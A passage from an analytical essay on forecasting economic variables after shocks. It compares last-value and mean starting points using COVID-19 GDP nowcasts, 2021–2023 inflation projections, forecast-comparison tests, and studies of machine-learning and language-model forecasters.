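Forecasters can get this protection while keeping their model. An intercept correction adds a recent forecast error to the next forecast to put it "back on track", as *Seeing into the Future* describes it. If the model forecasts the mean, 2, and the last observation is 8, the full correction gives 2 + (8 − 2) = 8, which is the last-value forecast. Half the correction gives 5. The fraction of the error added is the weight w on the last observation.

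If a model already responds to the last value, a full correction can overshoot. With ρ = 0.3, the model's own forecast after the first 8 is 3.8. Adding the last error of 6 gives 9.8, higher than any value the series has reached. If the shift lasts, this forecast is 1.8 points too high, and the next correction brings it to exactly 8. If the 8 was a spike, the forecast is 7.8 points too high, compared with 6 for the last-value forecast.

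Castle, Hendry and Andrew Martinez limit this drawback with smoother methods, which average several recent observations or errors instead of using only one. The two-value average in the table shows the trade-off. After the spike, it makes two misses of 3 where the last value makes one of 6, which halves the sum of squared errors after the first period. After the lasting shift, it makes one additional miss of 3. A longer window reduces the squared error after a spike but increases it after a lasting shift, and a window that covers the whole history gives the old mean.

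### Correcting COVID-19 nowcasts with errors from 2008

An intercept correction needs a recent forecast error, but early in a crisis there may be none. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, used errors from the financial crisis instead. They forecast US GDP with the data available at the end of April 2020, just before BEA published its first figure for the first quarter, so they had GDP to the end of 2019 and monthly indicators to March. They used 11 versions of a regression that links quarterly growth directly to a monthly indicator, and ran them with six indicators.

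They then ran the same models from the equivalent point in 2008, with GDP to June and monthly data to September, and recorded the errors for each quarter up to the third quarter of 2011. They added each error to the new forecast at the same horizon. As an alternative, they estimated the models only on data from the financial crisis and the recovery. The table shows the average nowcast for the first quarter of 2020, for which BEA's first figure was −4.8%.

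| Monthly indicator | Uncorrected (%) | With 2008 errors added (%) | Estimated on crisis data only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3 | −0.5 | −4.2 |
| Employment | 2.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Credit spread | −0.4 | −2.9 | 1.2 |
| Stock market volatility (VIX) | −0.3 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Purchasing managers' survey | 2.1 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Financial conditions index | 3.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

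The intercept correction improved five of the six nowcasts and reduced the average miss from 5.6 points to 3.2. Estimating on crisis data instead reduced it to 3.6. The correction worsened only the nowcast based on industrial production, which had been the most accurate indicator in the financial crisis and in the uncorrected nowcasts. Several of the models that used industrial production had been too pessimistic about the third quarter of 2008, so the correction raised a nowcast that was already too high.

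The improvement concerns only one quarter, and Foroni and colleagues already knew the outcome when they finished their first version in June 2020. The correction did less well in the later quarters, which are a better test of the idea. Nearly all the uncorrected models that used industrial production forecast that GDP would return to its pre-pandemic level during 2021, whereas the corrected average stayed below that level until at least the end of 2022. BEA's third estimates show that GDP was within about 1% of its pre-pandemic level by the first quarter of 2021.

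Foroni and colleagues also corrected the Philadelphia Fed's survey forecasts from before the collapse.

| Quarter of 2020 | Survey median (%) | Corrected (%) | Outcome (%) | Effect on the miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1.7 | −1.7 | −4.8 | 3.3 smaller |
| Q2 | 2.1 | −7.4 | −32.9 | 9.5 smaller |
| Q3 | 2.0 | −4.1 | 33.1 | 6.1 larger |
| Q4 | 2.1 | −0.6 | 4.0 | 2.7 larger |

The correction carried over the slow recovery after 2008 along with the size of the fall. It also made the forecasts from different models and indicators much more alike. One common component accounted for 65% of their variation before the correction and more than 94% after it. The forecasts now had the same slow recovery built in, so their agreement was not evidence of accuracy.

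### Inflation in 2021 and 2022

Inflation is the main recent case in which expecting a quick return to normal was the worse error. In *A Snapshot of Central Bank (Two Year) Forecasting*, Goodhart and Pradhan (2023) examined the inflation forecasts that the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England made two years ahead. In most cases the forecast was nearly constant at the inflation target, partly because a central bank that expected to miss its target in two years would change its policy. These forecasts worked for a long time because inflation averaged close to target until the end of 2021.

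The Fed's policymakers publish projections each December. The next table uses their median projections of inflation in consumer spending prices, measured from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next. The last value is their estimate for the year just ending, and the outcome is the estimate they published a year later.

| Projection made in | Last value (%) | Fed projection (%) | Outcome (%) | Last-value miss (points) | Fed miss (points) | Miss of a constant 2% (points) |
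|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| December 2021 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| December 2022 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| December 2023 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

In December 2021 the policymakers' forecast kept only 18% of the gap between inflation and the 2% target, when keeping slightly more than 100% would have been right. A year later they kept 31%, when 22% would have been right. The last value was therefore a far better forecast than theirs in the first year and a far worse one in the second. Over all four years its mean absolute error was 1.9 points, compared with 1.7 for the Fed and 2.0 for a constant 2%. Inflation stayed high for too long for forecasts of an immediate fall to be accurate, but it did not settle at a new level the way it does in the pure level-shift example.

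Private forecasters made the same mistake at the end of 2021. US consumer price inflation was then 7%, and the median economist in a Bloomberg survey expected about 4.3% for 2022, according to The Business Standard's *Fed and ECB's failure to spot inflation is proving costly now*. Consumer prices in 2022 were on average 8.0% higher than in 2021, so the survey forecast was about 3.7 points too low. A forecast equal to the last observation would have been 1.0 point too low.

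Forecast errors were large even over a few months. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022) found that euro area inflation in the first quarter of 2022 was 2.0 points above the ECB's December projection, the largest one-quarter-ahead error since the projections began in 1998. Inflation was 6.1% in that quarter, and the latest monthly figure before the projection had been 4.9%, so a forecast that repeated it would have been 1.2 points too low. Other central banks and forecasters also failed to anticipate the rapid rise in inflation, according to the Riksbank's *Cruising to victory or a dead heat?*, which compared ten central banks, including Sweden's.

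Assumptions about energy prices, which come from outside the inflation models, explain about three-quarters of the errors in the euro area, according to the ECB. But the projections also responded too little to recent inflation. In *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024) found some rigidities that may explain part of the occasional bias, particularly in projections that exclude energy and food.

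As inflation fell in 2023, the Fed underestimated how far it would fall. Buiter and Rahbari (2024), in *Why have inflation forecasts been so wrong?*, noted that in June 2023 Fed policymakers expected inflation excluding food and energy to be 3.9% in the fourth quarter, and it was 3.2%. The latest figure available in June was 4.7%. Using that figure as the forecast would have missed by 1.5 points, and using the Fed's 2% target would have missed by 1.2. The Fed's forecast was between the two and missed by 0.7.

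### Random-walk benchmarks

Using the last value as the forecast worked well in economics long before the pandemic. In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared leading economic models of exchange rates with a random walk, which predicts that the rate will stay at its last value. The models were no more accurate at horizons of up to a year, even when given the actual later values of variables such as interest rates. In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found that repeating the past year's US inflation rate predicted the next year's at least as well as standard models that used unemployment.

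A later study, which BNP Paribas summarised in 2021, examines the Fed's internal forecasts of core inflation from 1997 to 2008. Beyond one year ahead, simple methods, including a random walk and methods based on the past behaviour of inflation, tended to do better than the Fed's staff. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) concludes more generally that naive forecasts are often hard to beat consistently.

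These results are weaker evidence for starting from the last value after a shock than they seem. A random walk forecasts no change in the level of the exchange rate. The equivalent for GDP is a forecast of zero growth, which is close to forecasting the mean growth rate. Atkeson and Ohanian's benchmark carries a growth rate forward, but it uses the average over a year, so it resembles the smoother methods more than a restart from a single quarter. It also succeeded in a period when inflation was low and stable and the last value was never far from the mean.

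### The Golden Rule and its critics

The maxim that forecasters should be conservative comes from Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015). In *Golden rule of forecasting*, they define a conservative forecast as one that is consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. They reject the narrower idea of predicting less change when the situation is uncertain, because existing knowledge can point to a large change, for example after a poor country has removed major barriers to trade.

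Several of the 28 guidelines favour the no-change forecast. The most relevant one covers series whose recent trend conflicts with the causal forces acting on them. Under this guideline, forecasters ask a few experts which way those forces push, and ignore the trend if the forces oppose it. In a test on 20 annual series of this kind, ignoring the trend reduced the typical error by 18% for forecasts one year ahead and by 40% for forecasts six years ahead.

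In July 2020, reopening was pushing GDP up after its collapse, so the guideline implied a forecast that GDP would stay at its last observed level. That forecast was much better than extending the collapse but still far too low, because the guideline removes a misleading trend without predicting a rebound.

However, the rule can also lead to the long-run trend or something else instead of the last value, depending on what the forecaster knows. Armstrong and colleagues warn against reducing a long-established trend that has strong causes. When short and long trends point in different directions, they advise moving towards the long one as the horizon lengthens.

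Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, object that no simple rule applies without reference to the data. They compared common methods on 998 monthly series from a forecasting competition. A method that gradually flattens trends did best overall. ARIMA, a family of models fitted automatically to each series, was second in almost every group of series. On series where the methods' relative performance was stable, ARIMA was about 35% more accurate than simpler methods such as exponential smoothing. Fildes and Petropoulos also consider it an open question whether the last-value forecast is conservative compared with the plain average of the data.

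In *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) replied that the winning method satisfies most of their guidelines and that the rule already requires forecasters to analyse the situation first. Both points are fair, but in making the second they concede much of the objection. If "conservative" means consistent with all relevant knowledge, a forecaster cannot tell from the word alone whether to start at the last value or the mean. The forecaster has to study the series and the shock, as Fildes and Petropoulos recommend.

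### Signs that a shock will last

The most useful sign that a shock will reverse is a known cause with a known end, such as the lockdowns that governments were already lifting in May 2020. A known cause is not enough. In 2021 forecasters could name the supply bottlenecks that were raising prices, but the bottlenecks lasted longer than the ECB expected. A strike with a settlement date or a tax change with a fixed expiry gives a firmer reason to expect a reversal than a shortage that should end once factories catch up.

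The number of series that move together is easier to observe but harder to interpret. A jump in a single series usually deserves little weight, but a movement that many series share can also be temporary, as in April 2020. A shared movement is better evidence of persistence when the shock started in one place and then spread. A rise in inflation that comes from energy prices alone can reverse when energy gets cheaper, but one that has spread to wages, rents and services can continue even then.

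Policy can make a shock shorter or longer. Foroni and colleagues noted in 2020 that financial conditions had deteriorated less than in 2008, possibly because central banks had reacted quickly. That was a reason to expect a faster recovery than the forecast errors from 2008 implied. Goodhart and Pradhan found that after both crises, central banks underestimated how strongly expansionary policy and the economy's resilience would revive output and then inflation. By December 2022, the Fed had raised its interest rate from near zero to above 4% in nine months, so there was more reason to expect inflation to fall than a year earlier.

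The forecaster's own errors, which are available for any series, can also help show whether a shock is temporary or lasting. A temporary shock to the level of GDP produces growth errors of opposite signs, as in the second and third quarters of 2020, while a lasting shift produces a run of errors with the same sign. The ECB's projections began to underestimate inflation in the first quarter of 2021, and Chahad and colleagues found that the gap widened from the third quarter. If errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of four underestimates in a row is 1 in 16. By the end of 2021, this run was a good reason to give recent inflation more weight, although the forecasts had already been too low for a year.

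## How much the pandemic evidence can prove

The case for starting near the mean depends heavily on the third quarter of 2020, when GDP and exports both rebounded. The comparisons use different quarters, series and models, but they all cover the same pandemic, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would. Evidence from other periods supports part of the case, but few studies test the starting point itself.

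### How one quarter can reverse a ranking

The comparison of last-value and mean forecasts for US GDP gives opposite answers depending on where it stops.

| Quarters included | RMSE of last-value forecasts (points) | RMSE of mean forecasts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020:Q1 to 2020:Q2 | 19.5 | 24.4 |
| 2020:Q1 to 2020:Q3 | 41.4 | 26.8 |
| 2020:Q1 to 2021:Q1 | 34.6 | 20.9 |

Anyone who did this calculation in August 2020 would have preferred the last value, and by November the same calculation favoured the mean.

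Squared errors make such reversals more likely, because reducing one miss from 31 points to 30 lowers the total slightly more than reducing twenty misses from 2 points to 1 each.

### The New York Fed's model against the historical mean

*New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) tests the New York Fed's original factor model on the 74 quarters from 2002 to mid-2020. The bank published the nowcasts from 2016 onwards as it made them, and reconstructed the earlier ones from historical data vintages. The paper uses 21 weekly nowcasts for each quarter, starting 20 weeks before BEA's advance estimate, or about three weeks before the quarter began.

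The two benchmarks were the average growth rate since 1970 and an autoregression on the last two quarters of growth, which gives recent values some weight. The table shows RMSEs in percentage points, measured against BEA's second estimates.

| Weeks before release | Expansions, model | Expansions, mean | Expansions, autoregression | 2007–09 recession, model | 2007–09 recession, mean | 2007–09 recession, autoregression |
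|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

In expansions, the mean was more accurate than the model until about four weeks before the release, by which time the quarter was over. Twenty weeks before the release, the model's mean squared error was 72% higher than the mean's. The final nowcasts were about as accurate as the mean. Their mean squared error was 9% lower when measured against BEA's advance estimates and 7% higher against the figures available in September 2020.

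The model's advantage in the recession came mostly from data on the quarter itself. Its RMSE was 12% below the mean's at 20 weeks and 72% below it by the release. A forecaster who had started every quarter at the mean would have done better than the model in expansions and only a little worse in the recession, but would then have needed to follow the incoming data closely. This is the best support outside the pandemic for a conservative start with a high gain, although it covers only one earlier recession, which lasted seven quarters.

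The autoregression gives more direct evidence on how much weight to give the last observation. Its mean squared error over the 72 quarters before the pandemic was 9% lower than the mean's once the previous quarter's figure was available. The error formula gives the same gain for the best weight when persistence is 0.3. But the autoregression was less accurate than the mean in expansions, so the whole gain came from the seven recession quarters.

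Adding the first half of 2020 reversed the result for the earliest nowcasts. Before the pandemic, the model's mean squared error at 20 weeks was 17% higher than the mean's. With those two quarters included, it was 5% lower. Siliverstovs traced the reversal to the second quarter of 2020 alone. Neither method predicted the collapse. The published averages imply an RMSE over the two quarters of 23.6 points for the model and 25.0 for the mean.

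The sample stops just before the rebound. The New York Fed's nowcast for the third quarter, made 20 weeks before BEA's first figure, was 45.6 points too low, while the mean forecast missed by 30.8. Including that quarter would reverse the ranking again and leave the model's mean squared error about 40% above the mean forecast's.

The second quarter of 2020 also made late data look harmful. In the earlier sample, the model's mean squared error fell from 5.6 at 20 weeks before the release to 2.2 at the release. With 2020 included, the error was lowest seven weeks before the release, at 3.7, and then rose to 6.8. It rose because the model's forecast for that quarter was close to the outcome in May and then moved away from it.

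### The forecaster's dilemma

A forecaster using these results has to know whether the economy is in an expansion or a recession, which is often clear only later. The split also puts the mean at a disadvantage. The mean forecast never predicts a recession, so it is bound to do badly in quarters selected because the economy was shrinking, while the errors from extending a recession into the recovery are counted as expansion errors. The New York Fed's nowcast for the third quarter of 2009, the first after the recession, rose from −1.8% in late May to 5.1% by the end of October.

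If people judge forecasts only after something extreme has happened, forecasters do best by always predicting extremes. Lerch and colleagues (2015) named this general problem, which they first met in an example from weather forecasting, in *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

Suppose GDP growth each quarter has a 5% chance of being −30% and is otherwise 2%. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 0.4%. If we judge forecasts only on the collapses, always predicting −30% looks better, because it is exactly right while the 0.4% forecast misses by 30.4 points. Over all quarters, however, the RMSE is 7.0 points for the 0.4% forecast and 31.2 for the −30% forecast.

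Selecting a comparison because a rebound followed creates the same bias, but in favour of forecasts that move away from the last value. Suppose that after a fall of 30%, growth is equally likely to be 30% or −30%. The best forecast is zero. If we count only the rebounds, the mean beats the last value, and a forecast of 30% beats both. The last value is exactly right whenever there is a second collapse. The Philadelphia Fed's survey showed that the outcome was uncertain in May 2020.

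A fairer comparison would select quarters by what forecasters knew beforehand, for example by taking every quarter that followed an extreme fall. It would include the first quarter of 2009, when US GDP fell again after its sharp drop at the end of 2008. Hopp's export study mostly avoids this problem because it includes the contraction, when the cautious model did worse. But the pandemic was an obvious choice to study partly because growth reversed so sharply, and a long slump would have made the cautious model look much worse.

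### Testing a difference that lasts three quarters

The Diebold–Mariano test, which Jackson and Rivera Greenwood used for world trade, divides the average difference between two forecasts' squared errors by its standard error:

t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n)

*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) proves that one extreme quarter can make this test useless. If the difference is D in one of n quarters and tiny by comparison in the others, the average difference is about D ÷ n. The standard deviation is about D ÷ √n, so the standard error is also about D ÷ n. However large D becomes, t stays close to 1 in size, and statistical significance usually requires about 2.

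The five pandemic quarters are close to this case. The mean forecast's mean squared error was 64% lower than the last-value forecast's, but the simplest version of the test gives a t-statistic of only about 1.1. The test could hardly have given a significant result, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the two methods were equally good.

Iacone and colleagues recommend two alternatives to the Diebold–Mariano test. If the dates of the unusual period are known, the S test checks whether the difference in accuracy between two forecasters in that period falls outside the range seen in normal times. If the dates are unknown, the MAX procedure compares the largest difference in a recent period with the largest in an earlier one. In simulations of 80 quarters, the researchers multiplied the variance of the noise in one forecaster's information by eight for a single quarter. The S test detected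 the change in 67% of the simulations and the MAX procedure in 61%, compared with 3% for the Diebold–Mariano test.

They then compared the Philadelphia Fed survey's median nowcast of nominal GDP, which includes inflation, with a forecast of no change in the level of GDP. From 2000 to 2019, the survey's mean squared error was 22% of the no-change forecast's, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic was a highly significant −7.3. (The paper labels these errors RMSEs, but they are consistent with its other figures only if they are mean squared errors.) Adding the first three quarters of 2020 lowered the ratio to 16% but weakened the statistic to −1.9, which was no longer significant.

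The MAX procedure and two of the three versions of the S test detected the change. The squared errors differed by 97 in one pandemic quarter, whereas the largest difference before 2020 was 6. The third version missed it because it used the pandemic quarters themselves to estimate what was normal.

This is good evidence that well-informed forecasters beat a naive benchmark by more during the pandemic than before it. It doesn't settle whether to start a forecast from the mean or the last value, because the benchmark held the level of GDP constant instead of repeating its growth rate. The economists also made their forecasts during the quarter in question, when some of its data was already available. A significant result for three quarters shows only that those quarters differed from the previous twenty years, not what will happen in the next crisis.

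### Twelve methods in three crises

*Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (Hopp, 2022) compared 12 methods for nowcasting US GDP growth across more than one crisis. The test periods were 1972–1983 (which included three recessions), 2005–2010, and 2016 to the third quarter of 2021. Hopp used revised data and removed the figures that would not yet have been available on each date. The earliest nowcasts used the data available in the first month of the quarter.

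The next table gives the RMSE of five methods at that early date, divided by the RMSE of an ARMA model that forecasts GDP growth from its own past. The Bayesian VAR is a vector autoregression whose coefficients are pulled towards values chosen in advance. The last two methods average or add up many decision trees, which split the data through a sequence of yes-or-no questions.

| Method | 1972–1983 | 2005–2010 | 2016–2021 |
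|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| DFM | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.93 |

The LSTM's early nowcasts were better than the DFM's in the pandemic and the financial crisis, but not in 1972–1983. The Bayesian VAR had the best early nowcasts in 1972–1983 and the financial crisis. It also made the largest revisions of all 12 methods in the financial crisis and the pandemic, so a model that reacts strongly can still produce good early nowcasts.

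The export study's labels "reactive" and "cautious" also do not apply consistently to GDP nowcasts. From one month to the next, the DFM revised its nowcasts about twice as much as the LSTM in 1972–1983, about half as much in 2005–2010 and by nearly the same amount in 2016–2021. How much a model revises its forecasts depends on the data and settings as well as the type of model.

None of the 12 methods is a pure mean or last-value forecast. The random forest and the gradient-boosted trees come closest to a mean forecast, because their early nowcasts stayed near the average. Their RMSEs were within 7% of the ARMA model's in every period. The ARMA model was the most accurate of these three in the calm years before 2020, but it then forecast a large fall for the third quarter of 2020. The top three methods in the table beat all three of these models in every period, so monthly indicators improved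 on both the mean and GDP's own past, even at the start of a quarter.

Hopp ranked the LSTM first overall, but a quarter of the score rewards small revisions. Without that part, the Bayesian VAR would rank first. Hopp also tested three ways to fill in missing recent data: the mean, ARMA forecasts and a more complex statistical method. All three gave similar accuracy, so mean-filling probably explains little of the LSTM's success here.

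### Pre-trained models and language models

Newer forecasting tools add little to this evidence so far. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested how well such models predict New Zealand's annual GDP growth one quarter ahead. The models had been trained on large collections of series from many fields and received no further training on the series they forecast.

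The largest version of Moirai, a model from the software company Salesforce, missed by 0.15 points on average in 2017–2019. In 2020–2022 it missed by 2.54 points, compared with 6.42 for the last-value forecast. The difference between the two forecasts in 2020–2022 was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but a Diebold–Mariano test on 12 pandemic quarters has little power to detect a real difference. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues also observed that the pre-trained models' forecasts overshot just after a shock subsided.

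That resembles the danger of starting from the last value, but the study does not show whether starting at the mean would have avoided it. It had no mean benchmark and did not follow the estimates as data arrived within a quarter. Each annual growth rate also shares three of its four quarterly changes with the one before, so results for annual growth may not apply to quarterly growth. The researchers acknowledge that the models' training data may have included the New Zealand series, in which case memorization would partly explain their accuracy in 2020.

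*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having language models with web search forecast 16 US indicators before the figures were released. The main test covered November 2025 to March 2026 and used four models from 2025. The best, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists on a score that weights each indicator by its effect on share prices. But the models began forecasting only in the last week of the month being forecast, and nothing like 2020 happened during the test, so the test provides no evidence on starting estimates or on extreme shocks.

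One result from July and August 2026 concerns shrinkage, though towards the consensus rather than the mean. A single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent predicted departures from the consensus that averaged 0.97 times their usual historical size, while the actual departures averaged 0.62 times that size. It got their direction right only 38% of the time and scored below the consensus. A team of agents using the same model predicted departures averaging 0.26 times the usual size, got the direction right 54% of the time and scored slightly above the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the team may have predicted smaller departures because it reconciled two independent estimates. Getting the direction right more often also improved the team's score, so the result does not show how much shrinkage alone helped.

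In May 2020, reading the news helped the economists forecast a rebound. Language models can read the news too, but testing them on 2020 would not be a fair way to find out whether they could have made the same forecast, because their training data includes what happened.
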